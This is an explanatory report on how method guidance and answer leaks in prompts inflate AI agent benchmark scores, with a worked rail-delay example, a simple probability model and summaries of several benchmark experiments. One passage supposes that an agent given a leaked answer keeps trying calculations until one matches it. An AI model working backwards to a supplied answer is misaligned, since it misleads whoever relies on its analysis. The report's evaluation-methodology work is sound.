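# How detailed prompts can hide the limits of AI agents

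## What a question can hand to the agent, and why that affects the score

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code interpreter, until it judges its task done. On each turn, the model chooses an action, and a program carries it out and returns the result. In *From Simple to Impossible*, Lovin and Wallsten (2025) had such agents fetch data from a US government website. The model could take up to fifty steps, each time receiving a screenshot and responding with an action such as a click.

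The prompt is the text that gives the agent its task, and the questioner is whoever writes it, whether an ordinary user or someone designing a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Its grader, a program or a person, decides whether each result passes, and the agent's score is usually the share of results that pass.

Most tasks worth giving to an agent involve decisions as well as labour, such as which data, comparison and formula to use, and when to stop. A questioner who knows how to do the task can make the hardest of these decisions while writing the prompt, often without noticing, and the agent then carries out a plan it did not have to find. A grader who sees only the result cannot tell that some of the intelligence behind it came from the questioner rather than the language model. This is not a problem for a user who just wants the job done, but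 it is when somebody uses the score to predict how the agent would perform for a person who did not know the plan.

### One question about trains, asked four ways

The following example is invented. A rail company brought in a new timetable on some of its lines and kept the old one on the rest. An analyst at the company has a file with the scheduled and actual arrival times of every train, and wants to know whether the new timetable cut delays. The mean delays, in minutes, come out like this:

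| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines with the new timetable | 9 | 7 | −2 |
| Lines that kept the old timetable | 8 | 7 | −1 |

Delays on the changed lines fell by 2 minutes after the timetable change, but delays on the other lines also fell by 1 minute, so something else, perhaps milder weather, was helping the whole network. If the changed lines would have gained that minute anyway, the timetable's own effect is 1 minute. Statisticians call this calculation difference in differences, and it assumes that the two groups of lines would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Looking only at the changed lines would give an effect of 2 minutes, and comparing the two groups only after the change would give 0, because both rows show 7 minutes. The arithmetic is trivial each time, so getting the right answer depends on choosing the right comparison.

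The analyst could attach the file and write the goal alone:

> Did the new timetable cut delays?

People often ask colleagues questions like this, but this one leaves open which months to compare, whether a train two minutes late counts as delayed, and what to do about cancelled trains. An agent that reports the share of trains more than five minutes late has answered a sensible reading of the question, but a grader expecting the answer "1 minute" would still fail it. A prompt is underspecified when it leaves open which of several results the questioner wants. Failure on such a prompt is weak evidence about the agent, because the fault may lie in the question.

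A longer request closes those gaps:

> The new timetable began on the Coast and Valley lines on 2 March 2026. How much did it change mean delay on those lines, in minutes per train, from March to May 2026 compared with the same months of 2025? Delay means minutes late at the final stop. Count early trains as zero and leave out cancelled ones.

All of this is specification, the part of a prompt that fixes what counts as a correct result. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) offers a rough test for whether a specification is complete. If two experts read the description and each write a grading program, both programs should pass the same answers. The essay draws on the building of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The longer timetable request nearly meets this test. A reader with statistical training will take "effect" to rule out the answer of 2, and the text contains no hint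 of how to arrive at 1.

Now the analyst adds a sentence:

> Work out how mean delay changed on the lines that kept the old timetable, and subtract that from the change on the Coast and Valley lines.

This is method guidance, the part of a prompt that explains how to reach the result. The correct answer doesn't change, and the grader can stay the same. But the agent no longer has to notice that the plain before-and-after difference is misleading, which was the only hard part of the task. It now only has to load a file, take four averages and subtract.

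Last, the analyst might write:

> Our consultants put the effect at one minute. Please confirm this from the data.

An answer leak is anything in the prompt or the files that reveals the result, such as a draft memo in the same folder as the data. If the leaked answer is 1 and the agent's first calculation gives 2, the agent has a reason to try other calculations until one gives 1. A grader then learns very little from seeing the right number.

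Real prompts mix these kinds of help. Two of Lovin and Wallsten's requests were for the most recent data on fibre broadband in Iowa, from the same website, but only one included the words "click the 'Download' button", which are method guidance. Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips (2024), in *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents*, asked agents how many people in China have a disposable income above 100,000 yuan a year. Their prompt required official government figures. That requirement is part of the specification, because the scoring penalised agents that relied on unofficial figures. But the prompt also included the words "You may fit parametric distributions or reason by analogy", which gave away a step in the method. All four solution strategies in the scoring guide involve fitting a distribution, meaning a standard mathematical curve for how incomes are spread.

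Other sentences are hard to classify. Suppose the rail analyst had added to the specification, "Leave out any improvement that would have happened anyway." This could simply clarify which number the analyst wants, or it could warn the agent that the timetable didn't cause all of the two-minute improvement. An agent with that warning would need little more to think of checking the other lines. One way to decide is to remove the sentence and ask whether the same results would still pass. If both of Bercovich's experts would still reject an answer of 2, the sentence added nothing to the specification and only helped with the method. If one of them would accept 2, the prompt is underspecified without the sentence. In the timetable request, the word "effect" probably rules out 2 for statisticians but not for everyone else, so the classification depends on which readers one has in mind.

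Mühlbacher and colleagues met a borderline case when they wanted agents to find original sources on relations between Russia and China. An early version of the prompt asked for "primary" sources. A later one defined "original", which was what they really wanted, and asked for those instead. Agents that keep an explicit written plan did markedly better on the early version, and the researchers suspect that the familiar word primed the model better for the search. They ran each agent only once per task, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it illustrates how a word chosen to describe what to find can also affect how an agent searches. Dates can also affect the search. Lovin and Wallsten's agents fetched older files more successfully when asked for changes between December 2022 and December 2024 than when asked for "all" the data. With the dated prompt, the year most often missing was 2023, which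 the prompt did not name.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about helpful prompts comes down to a short argument:

1. People read the score as the agent's ability at the whole task.
2. The questioner made some of the task's decisions in the prompt.
3. The agent, left to itself, would have got some of those decisions wrong.
4. The people who will use the agent will not supply those decisions.

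Therefore the score overstates what the agent will do for those people.

Each premise calls for its own kind of evidence, and only one of the four is about the agent.

Premise 1 is about readers, so the evidence for it is how developers, buyers and journalists describe a score. A benchmark's makers can keep it from applying by describing the score narrowly themselves. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025), a set of 89 web research tasks whose prompts give little help, restricts its findings to "low-elicitation prompting". Elicitation is the effort, through prompts and tools, to get a model's best performance. A benchmark with helpful prompts could state the opposite restriction. Lovin and Wallsten give a reason for readers to care about the difference. They write that an agent is useful if it does complex tasks from detailed instructions or simple tasks without being told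 how, but that the most useful agent does complex tasks without being told how. A score from heavily guided prompts is evidence that an agent is useful to people who can write the guidance, but many readers will take it as evidence of wider usefulness.

We can check premise 2, that the prompt contains decisions which belong to the task, by comparing the prompt with a list of what a competent person would have to decide. A good scoring guide already provides that list. In another of their tasks, Mühlbacher and colleagues asked for reliable forecasts relevant to whether bitcoin would trade above $90,000 before 2025. They gave credit for thinking to look at prediction markets and at options, which are contracts whose prices imply a probability for the event. According to their notes, using options separates a very good answer from an adequate one. The prompt mentions neither. If it had said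 "check option prices too", the questioner would have made the most demanding choice in the task. The essay *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* (2026) similarly argues that in science generally, the hard part is often knowing which equation applies, not typing it in once somebody has supplied it. It also counts searching for missing constants as a fair part of the test for any agent with internet access.

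An agent can also get help from text added to its prompt alongside the question. The questions in Deep Research Bench are a few sentences long, but before each run a language model picked tips from a list the researchers had compiled and added them to the agent's prompt. The tips were meant to stop agents from trying to telephone people or giving up too early. This help is mild, and users would get it too if a company built the same tips into its product, but a reader who saw only the question wouldn't know the agent had received it.

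Reading prompts cannot establish premise 3, because a capable agent might have made the questioner's decisions correctly without being asked. Someone has to remove the guidance and run the agent again. They also need to check the records of those runs as well as the scores, since an agent may fail the unguided task for a reason unrelated to the missing guidance. The experiment also works in reverse. When a task looks unfairly hard, Bercovich suggests temporarily naming the method in the instructions. If the grader then accepts the agent's result, the difficulty was in choosing the method. For disputes over missing information, Bercovich suggests adding the disputed fact to the prompt. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew that one fact. Bercovich would call such a task weak, whereas the essay on coding tricks treats finding the missing fact as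 the task. This disagreement matters less for premise 3 than it seems, since either way the agent did not supply the fact and would not supply it for a user.

Premise 4 is about users, and the best evidence for it would be a large sample of what they type. The literature mostly offers experienced judgement instead. Bercovich writes that very few people write a full page of precise requirements by hand before giving an agent a task, and Bosse and colleagues kept their prompts short because they thought short prompts were closer to what agents receive in real use, but neither gives a count. A more general reason to believe the premise is that writing method guidance takes knowledge. Lovin and Wallsten mention in a footnote that the person who wrote their prompts had worked with the broadband data extensively and knew the structure of the files and the website. A newcomer to those data could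 not have named the button to click without first looking for it.

*Being a Long Prompter* (2026), a blog post from UW PLSE, a programming research group at the University of Washington, takes the opposite view of what agents are for. It argues that the impressive thing about current agents is how precisely they carry out long prompts. When a prompt is short, the agent decides whatever was left out, including details the user may turn out to care about. The post criticizes evaluators who ask a new model for an application that shows satellite positions and then judge models by which built the fancier interface, although nobody had asked for a fancy one.

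This complaint is correct about missing specification, and a fair benchmark has to respect it, but it does not apply to method guidance. The rail analyst cares very much that the answer is the timetable's true effect, but may have no opinion, or a wrong one, about how to isolate it. UW PLSE sorts the contents of a prompt in much the same way, into core requirements, background, and implementation details, and holds that implementation details usually do no harm. That is sensible advice for daily work, but in a test the implementation details are the part that changes what the score means.

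The post gives reason to doubt premise 4, because it shows a user who supplies a great deal of guidance. In a long dictated prompt about software that reads subtitles from video, the developer explains how the first and last steps of a complicated procedure should change and leaves the agent to work out the steps in between. A score earned with guidance on those two steps would not overstate what the agent can do for this developer. The conclusion of the four-premise argument therefore always depends on who is using the agent. The same score can be accurate for the expert who maintains the software and far too high for the colleague who inherits it.

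The conclusion also depends on wrong decisions spoiling the result, and some do not. An agent may choose badly, notice that the output looks odd and go back. Other features of a test can lower the score. For example, a tight time limit or having no one to answer questions may make an agent look worse than it will be in use. The argument therefore shows that guidance on its own makes the score too high for users who will not give it, but does not establish the net error in a particular benchmark.

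### A simple model of the help

Suppose a task requires n decisions, the agent gets each one right independently with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability p^n. If the prompt correctly specifies k of the decisions, the agent has only n − k left to make, and its probability of success rises to p^(n−k).

In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to ask why agents fail more on long tasks. In their example, a coding agent that succeeds at each of four separate repairs 80 percent of the time should complete all four only about 41 percent of the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.41. This drop occurs even if the agent doesn't get worse at each repair as the task gets longer. They treat p^n as a null model, a simple baseline to compare with real results, and do not claim that agents behave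 this way.

To apply it to the trains, suppose that even the fully specified request leaves five decisions:

- whether to use the unchanged lines at all;
- which of them make a fair comparison, given that engineering works closed a few;
- whether to compare changes or only the later levels;
- whether to average over trains or over lines;
- how to treat records with a missing arrival time.

A prompt that names the unchanged lines to use and says to subtract their change fixes the first three. For two agents of different ability, the model gives these chances of success:

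| Chance of getting each decision right | All five decisions open | Three fixed, two open | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

Guidance raises both agents' scores, but it helps the weaker one more, so the gap between them shrinks from roughly 45 percentage points to 26. Someone comparing the guided scores would see a moderate difference between the agents, even though one usually succeeds without guidance and the other usually fails.

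Guidance can also widen the gap between agents, measured in percentage points. On a task with twenty decisions, the weaker agent succeeds about 1 percent of the time and the stronger about 36 percent. If guidance settles ten of those decisions, the figures become 11 and 60 percent, and the gap grows from 35 points to 49. The ratio of the two success rates always shrinks in this model, here from about thirty to less than six. Guidance on a very long task can thus reveal a difference between agents that was hidden before, because nearly every unguided run of the weaker agent fails.

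Peng and colleagues also quote a formula for the number of open decisions at which success drops below a chosen level s, which is the first whole number at or above log(s)/log(p). Success drops below 50% at the fourth open decision for the agent with p = 0.80, and at the fourteenth for the agent with p = 0.95. If a questioner quietly settles three decisions, that is therefore most of the number it takes to bring the weaker agent below even odds, but a small share of the number for the stronger agent.

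The model is wrong in several ways that matter. First, decisions differ in difficulty. If the probabilities differ, the chance of success is their product, and help with a decision removes its factor. Suppose an agent gets each of four timetable decisions right 95 percent of the time but thinks of the fifth, using the unchanged lines, only 40 percent of the time. Without help, it succeeds in about 33 percent of runs, the same as the weaker agent in the table. One sentence about the unchanged lines raises that to 81 percent. A questioner who knows the subject will tend to write down the step that people usually miss, so the number of sentences of guidance is a poor measure of their effect.

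The decisions are probably not independent either. An agent that understands why the unchanged lines matter will probably also see that it should compare changes rather than levels. In the extreme case, it gets either all five decisions right or all five wrong. Its chance of success is then p however many decisions the task has, and settling three of them in the prompt doesn't help, because an agent that lacks the understanding still gets the other two wrong. Decisions can also depend on each other because later work builds on earlier work. Peng and colleagues report results from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents repair a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when each repair began from a correct copy of the program, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Early mistakes made later repairs harder, which the simple formula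 does not account for. In other tasks, agents catch their mistakes and recover, and then the formula is too pessimistic. Advice about one decision may also show the agent what sort of problem it has, and so improve decisions that the prompt didn't mention.

The calculation also assumes that the agent carries out every decision perfectly. Lovin and Wallsten's agents, all models from 2024 and 2025, often did not. Even when the prompt named the button to click, their most common failure was to download the same file repeatedly without recognizing that they already had it. If e is the chance of flawless execution, the chance of success becomes e × p^n. Fixing decisions in the prompt therefore helps an agent less when it executes them poorly. With e at one half, the weaker agent's gain from the three fixed decisions drops from 31 points to about 16.

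The number of decisions is also not fixed in advance. Bosse and colleagues describe tasks in which the agent must find several numbers on the web and combine them to derive another. They write that the failure rate for one number, raised to the power of how many numbers the task needs, gives the failure rate for the whole task. They must mean the success rate, since a failure rate raised to a power would get smaller as the task grew. They add that doing well often depends on finding a strategy that needs fewer numbers. A questioner who supplies such a strategy removes decisions that the agent would otherwise have created for itself, so the benefit can be larger than the number of decisions named in the prompt suggests.

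### The guidance gap

The guidance gap is an agent's score with method guidance minus its score without it, on the same tasks and with the same grader. It is the quantity that bears most directly on premise 3. In the simple model it equals p^(n−k) − p^n, which is 31 points for the weaker agent and 13 for the stronger (last column of the table above).

The definition requires that only method guidance differs between the two prompts. For the timetable, the tester should compare the fully specified request with the same request plus the sentence about subtraction. If the tester instead compared the guided request with the bare "Did the new timetable cut delays?", the drop in score would include agents that measured delay in another way or chose other months, even though they may have analysed the data well. Bercovich has seen many benchmark tasks made by starting with a prompt that worked and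 removing words until the agent failed. A drop in score produced this way may only mean that the question stopped making sense. The model, the tools and the time limit must also stay the same, or the difference in score will include their effects as well as the effect of the guidance.

*CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build such a comparison. The benchmark has 94 tasks from published studies in computational materials science. A full prompt contains the scientific target, the inputs, the method and the required output. The reduced prompt leaves out only method guidance that the grader does not check, so the same grading program works for both. One task concerns magnons, which are waves in the magnetic order of a crystal. Its reduced prompt omits the two standard mathematical steps for obtaining their energies, but the agent still has to report the same energy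 difference, to within 10 percent of the reference value. An expert also reviewed each task for answer leakage. The paper uses this term more broadly than this report does, to include files that reveal the method or a shortcut as well as files that reveal the result.

In 42 of the 94 tasks, the full prompt contained no removable guidance, so the two versions are identical. Any gap between their scores can only come from chance variation between runs, so including these tasks makes the average gap smaller. A gap of 5 points over all 94 tasks would mean a gap of about 9 points over the 52 tasks where the prompts differ. Of those 52, 18 lost only explanations or hints, which would probably matter less than an explicit method.

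A small guidance gap may mean that the agent makes the decisions well unaided, as seems to be so for the stronger agents that Zhang and colleagues tested on single tasks, or that it fails with or without the advice. In the simple model, with three of the five decisions fixed, the gap is zero both for an agent that always decides correctly and for one that never does. It peaks at about 33 points for an agent that gets each decision right 74 percent of the time. An agent that improves from a very low level will therefore show a widening gap before the gap closes, and a tester who published only the gap could make that progress look like decline. Anyone who reports the gap has to report both scores as well.

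## Experiments that remove guidance and keep the task the same

The third premise is that an agent left to itself would get some decisions wrong. The direct way to test this is to delete the method guidance and change nothing else. Any change in the score then comes from the deleted text or from chance. Comparing a benchmark with helpful prompts to one with terse prompts would not work, because the tasks would differ too.

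Several groups ran experiments close to this design in 2026, with very different results. At one extreme, human hints raised an agent's mean score from 24 to 83 out of 100, while at the other, engineers' advice lowered the mean score from 77 to 74. Much of the difference depends on what the prompts contained and how well the agents performed without them.

### Worked procedures for stacking blocks

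An earlier experiment added guidance instead, to see how much it helped. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested three language models on Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver moves labelled blocks one at a time from a starting arrangement to a target one. Earlier papers had claimed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gives a model a few solved examples with the reasoning written out, could teach it a general procedure. If so, explaining a procedure once should help the model with every problem the procedure applies to.

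Part of the study used 261 very easy problems. Every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a stated order, so a person need only find the bottom block and add the others in turn. The guidance ranged from nothing to a worked procedure for exactly this kind of problem. The models solved these percentages:

| Guidance in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
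| None | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| What makes any plan valid, with an example | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| A procedure for every Blocksworld problem: put all blocks on the table, then rebuild | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| A procedure for building one stack from blocks on the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The explanation of valid plans, which applies to any planning problem, made little difference, and two of the three models did worse with it. A procedure for solving any Blocksworld problem raised GPT-4's score from 4 percent to more than 50. This procedure did nearly as well as the most specific prompt for the two OpenAI models and better for Claude 3 Opus. These figures support a weaker conclusion than Stechly and colleagues' claim that only the most specific prompt kept anything near the full gain.

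Their other main finding, which is harder to dispute, is that accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew, whatever the prompt. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems went up to 20, but the same procedure works for both. The models had learned less from the examples than their results on small stacks suggested. GPT-4's guidance gap was 55 points, and the person who wrote the examples had done most of the planning behind its 59 percent score.

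Those models could only reply in text, whereas an agent today can write a short program that stacks any number of blocks. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three versions of GPT-5.6 a set of 18 problems for which computer scientists know fast algorithms. With tools, the models solved 17, 17 and 18 of them. On 18 other problems, most of them harder, two of the models solved 10 and 12 with tools but only 2 each without. So an agent with a code interpreter hardly needs the worked examples for simple, well-known procedures. The newer experiments withhold the method for a piece of research, which is more demanding for an agent to work out.

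### Materials research with and without the method

CompMat-Bench, the set of 94 materials-science tasks with paired prompts, is the cleanest of these experiments. The tasks come from 15 studies, 14 of which appeared between January and March 2026. Zhang and colleagues excluded any study that was public before August 2025, so the methods are less likely to have been in a model's training data. The agents had software manuals but no internet access. An ordinary user's agent could search online for a missing method, so its guidance gap might be smaller.

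The magnon task is based on a study with three stages. A researcher simulates the electrons in chromium nitride, uses the results to derive how strongly neighbouring atoms' magnetic moments affect each other, and then calculates the energies of the magnetic waves. In the single task, the agent receives the results of the first two stages and does only the last. The reduced prompt leaves out two steps of that calculation: the Holstein–Primakoff expansion, which rewrites the magnetic moments as countable quanta, and the Bogoliubov diagonalization, which extracts the wave energies from the resulting equations.

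Zhang and colleagues also joined related tasks into eight workflows of three or four stages. In the magnon workflow, the agent runs all three stages itself, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Each agent had five hours per workflow and tried each one three times at both levels of guidance, which makes 24 runs per level. Seven models completed all four conditions. The single-task columns count only the 52 tasks whose two prompts differ:

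| Model | Single tasks, full guidance (of 52) | Single tasks, reduced (of 52) | Workflows, full guidance (of 24) | Workflows, reduced (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50 | 49 | 24 | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49 | 49 | 24 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 46 | 22 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 43 | 19 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | 28 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 32 | 31 | 13 | 8 |

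Removing the guidance had little effect on single tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed five fewer tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed four fewer, which Zhang and colleagues report as drops of 9 and 7 percentage points after rounding. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon passed no fewer than before. The combined pass rate for all seven models fell from 80 to 76 percent. In workflows it fell from 76 to 63 percent, and six of the seven models did worse without guidance.

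The paper's most striking figures are larger than this, but they include the effect of longer work as well as reduced guidance. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 36 points lower on reduced-guidance workflows than on fully guided single tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13 lower. Within workflows, reducing guidance lowered scores by 25 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 12.5 for Gemini 4 Argon and 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop for GPT-5.6 Sol is larger than its combined fall of 13 because it did slightly better on guided workflows than on guided single tasks.

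These samples are small. Gemini 4 Argon failed three of its 48 workflow runs, all with reduced guidance. If guidance made no difference, all three failures would land there by chance about 12 percent of the time. That figure is probably too low, because it treats the runs as independent, and an agent that misunderstands a workflow may well fail it three times. Chance is still a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because so many of the models moved in the same direction.

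DeepSeek V4.1 Flash instead did better with less guidance in workflows, passing two more runs, but its results are erratic. When Zhang and colleagues ran 20 fully guided single tasks five times each, DeepSeek had both passes and failures on 11 tasks, compared with three for Gemini 3.8 Flash and two for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison of full and reduced prompts on single tasks used only one run per prompt, so DeepSeek's loss of five tasks could easily be luck. Gemini's loss of four is better evidence because its results varied less across repeated runs.

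Zhang and colleagues distinguish failed runs in which the agent made a wrong physical choice from those in which it chose correctly but made a mistake in execution, such as a sign error in a formula. For the four strongest models in the table, removing guidance from workflows raised the number of runs with a wrong choice from 4 to 9, and the number with a correct choice but faulty execution from 3 to 13. So the deleted text had mostly helped the agents with execution. They often knew roughly what to do, but went wrong in the many small decisions that a sentence of method guidance would have settled.

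Some failures had other causes. With reduced guidance, Qwen3.8-Max passed five fewer workflows, and five more of its runs hit the time limit (14, up from 9). In the magnon workflow, nine of the 15 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues examined went wrong in the first stage, long before any calculation of wave energies. The agents had chosen unsuitable settings, and in most of these runs a quantity in their own output was four to eight times its value in the successful runs, but they carried on. An experienced researcher would have stopped there, whether or not the prompt named the later steps.

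The reduced prompts still give a good deal of guidance. In a task on heat flow between silicon and germanium, the reduced prompt omits the name of the standard method, atomistic Green's functions, but it defines the matrix to calculate and requires transmission and reflection to sum to one. A reader who knows the field could work out much of the approach from that. The gaps in CompMat-Bench therefore probably understate how much worse agents would do with no hint of the method.

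### Sixty research projects at four levels of guidance

In *ASI-Bench*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed much more guidance. The benchmark has 60 research tasks from 11 scientific fields, each with four prompts. A task's goal, data, required outputs and scoring rules are the same in all four. They tested 18 configurations, each a language model paired with a program that runs it as an agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Scores run from 0 to 100, with credit for partial success.

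One task supplies a series of snapshots of a changing two-dimensional pattern and asks the agent to model it and predict a later state. Its four prompts illustrate the levels:

| Level of guidance | Contents of the prompt for the pattern task | Mean score, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The equation that governs the pattern, the meaning of each coefficient, and formulas for solving it step by step | 50.91 |
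| Method only | The general type of equation, its main ingredients, and several suitable families of solver | 29.10 |
| Goal only | The data, the goal and the required outputs | 26.62 |
| Goal with distractions | The same, plus other equations, other methods, misleading notes and unrelated chatter | 26.99 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the second level as giving only the name of the method, but in the pattern task it also includes guidance from which a specialist would learn a lot. The prompt warns that the equation is hard to solve with ordinary time steps, recommends types of solver that can handle it, and advises the agent to analyse the two spatial directions separately.

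The agents apparently learned little. About 90 percent of the total loss occurs between the first two levels, while the prompt still names a suitable method. Leaving the choice of method to the agent adds only 2.5 points to the loss. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents struggle mainly with turning a method into a working procedure, and much less with choosing the method. The extra execution errors in CompMat-Bench support this conclusion.

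The pattern task is a reason to be careful with this conclusion. One of its stated goals is to find a mathematical model that reproduces the data, and the full prompt supplies the equation, which comes close to giving away the answer. At the lower levels, the coefficients have neutral names, so the agent must also work out which number belongs to which part of the equation. If the other 59 tasks resemble this one, the 22-point loss reflects two difficulties. The agents had to build a solver without instructions, which Zhou and colleagues emphasise, but they also had to infer the physics from the data.

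The small difference between the next two levels is also ambiguous, because both strong and weak agents can score about the same on each. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting scored 49.57 when the prompt named the method and 51.60 when it didn't, perhaps because it chooses methods well on its own. MiMo V2.5 Pro, running in its developer's own agent program, scored 11.33 and 11.50, perhaps because it could not carry out the named method.

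Naming a method may also help some runs and hurt others. On average, agents used the most tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) with the method-only prompt, about 6.9 million per task, compared with 4.35 million with full guidance and roughly 5.4 million with the goal alone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the agents had to work out the details of a method they had not chosen. But some agents clearly benefited from the suggestion. Kimi K3, running in Claude Code, scored 35 with the method and 28 without it.

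To help settle this, a tester could let the agent choose its own method and then give it a detailed procedure for that method. If the score returned to about 51, the choice had been sound and the agent had only lacked the procedure. If the score stayed low, the agent had chosen badly. ASI-Bench does not include this condition, and adding it would take a lot of work because someone would have to write a procedure for every reasonable method.

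Full guidance hid differences between agents. With it, GLM-5.3 scored 63.05 and GPT-5.6 Sol at its second-highest setting scored 62.75, but with the goal alone they scored 33.09 and 40.86. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting both scored about 72 with full guidance but were 11 points apart without it, although the Claude figure comes from a single run.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also tested in CompMat-Bench, where its scores on single tasks did not drop when the prompts were reduced. In ASI-Bench, it scored 20 to 22 points lower when given only the goal than when given full guidance. The two results are compatible because the CompMat-Bench tasks are shorter and their reduced prompts keep more of the method. The guidance gap depends on the task and on how much text the tester deletes as much as on the model, so it can't be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

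*PersonaScienceBench* (2026) restores some of the guidance. Its version of ASI-Bench gives the agent the goal-only prompt and a simulated researcher who can offer advice from the method-only version. The paper warns that the resulting score does not measure autonomous performance, which helps keep readers from mistaking it for an unguided score.

### One agent, three kinds of user

The previous experiments varied the amount of guidance. Shu and colleagues varied who wrote it, using MERLIN-BENCH, a benchmark in which an agent has to convince a checking program that a claim is true. In one type of task, the claim is that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The program picks one at random, scrambles its labels and sends it to the agent, which has to identify it. An agent that can tell the networks apart will answer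 correctly every time. If the networks were the same, the agent could only guess, and it would be very unlikely to guess correctly many times in a row.

The experiment used the 40 tasks that involve several rounds of questions like this, and one model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The added text imitated three kinds of user:

| User | Text added to the prompt | Tasks passed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | Nothing | 9 |
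| Engineer | Practical advice, such as recording the program's messages and leaving time for the final submission | 14 |
| Student | A general direction for this family of problems | 9 |
| Expert | The construction of this particular problem and a strategy for solving it | 22 |

The gains are unlikely to be due to chance. In three runs without added text, the model passed 9.3 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

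For the network tasks, the student prompt suggests looking for an "invariant", a property that stays the same when somebody renames the points. Over all 40 tasks, such hints reduced the number on which the agent's basic method was inadequate from 24 to 18. But the number on which it had broadly the right idea and still failed rose from 7 to 13, so the total number of failures did not change. A tester who looked only at passes would have concluded that the hints did nothing. As in ASI-Bench, a general idea of the method was not enough for the agent to complete the task.

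The engineer's advice contains no mathematics, but it still added five passes. The share of runs with practical errors, such as mishandling the exchange with the checking program, fell from 45 to 37.5 percent. A company could build this advice into its product, as it could the tips in Deep Research Bench.

The expert prompt had the largest effect, but its name is misleading. MERLIN-BENCH plants a special structure in each problem so that an efficient solution exists, and normally hides that structure from the agent. The expert prompt reveals how the problem was constructed, which a mathematician who came across the same two networks elsewhere would have to discover. The 13 extra passes therefore reflect both specialist knowledge and knowledge that only the problem's designer would have, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

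Without added text, GPT-5.6 Terra passes fewer than half as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model. With the expert prompt, Terra passed 22 tasks, about as many as the 21 Sol averaged without any added text. Someone who saw only these last two scores would think the models were equally capable.

Hints from people had an even larger effect in Trainee-Bench, a simulated workplace in which the agent plays an intern. In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o increasingly helpful hints on some of the hard tasks, and its mean score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current agents. The benchmark also hides passwords, manuals and spoken instructions, which the agent must find by exploring or asking. Fu and colleagues call their hints both "high-level insights" and "clues", so some hints may have supplied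 missing facts instead of guidance on method.

### Engineers whose advice lowered the score

More method guidance does not always raise the score. *Buildrix* (Jiang and Dong, 2026) collected tasks from building engineers, such as modelling a heat pump or shifting a building's energy use to cheaper hours. Its pilot tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on eight tasks, comparing a complete specification with the same specification plus the engineer's knowledge of how to do the work.

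The added knowledge lowered the mean score from 77 to 74 and the share of successful runs from 79 to 68 percent. Among 142 matched pairs of runs, the score rose in 40, fell in 59 and stayed the same in 43. The effect varied by task. Advice on fitting a simplified heat model to a building raised the mean score by 7 points, but advice on choosing between such models lowered it by 15, as agents spent more effort on validation and favoured more complicated models.

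The heat pump task shows how good advice can hold an agent back. In 15 of the 18 runs that received the engineer's workflow, the agent followed it step by step and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. In eleven other runs, the agent examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature and found cold-weather behavior that the engineer's method had missed. Those runs scored between 99.5 and 100. The third premise was false here, because many of the agents made a better decision than the engineer when left alone.

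Two differences help explain why Buildrix and ASI-Bench disagree. The Buildrix agents already scored 77 without the advice, which left little room for improvement, while the ASI-Bench agents averaged 27 with the goal alone. The benchmarks also grade work differently. Buildrix scores it against ground-truth data, so an agent can beat the engineer. In ASI-Bench, the author of a task also writes the program that generates the reference result. The full prompt in the pattern task essentially describes how to reproduce that result, so an agent would struggle to improve on the instructions.

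Jiang and Dong also tested agents on the engineers' first, incomplete requests. Replacing these with full specifications raised the mean score from 27 to 75, because many agents had done reasonable work but delivered it in the wrong form. In one task, nine runs fetched the correct weather data but failed because they left out coordinate columns that the request hadn't mentioned. The full specifications clarified what the engineers wanted, so this result has no bearing on the third premise. It does show how badly a tester would misjudge an agent by deleting part of the specification and blaming the agent for the lower score.

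### Different causes of the same gap

An agent can score lower without guidance even when it is capable of the whole task. The simplest reason is that finding a method takes longer than being given one, so the agent can run out of time, as probably happened to Qwen3.8-Max. Time limits can affect guided runs too. Gemini 4 Carbon failed to finish 34 of the fully guided tasks within an hour. When Zhang and colleagues allowed two and a half hours for those tasks, its total rose from 59 passes to 86. Giving extra time to the unguided runs that timed out would show how much of the guidance gap disappears.

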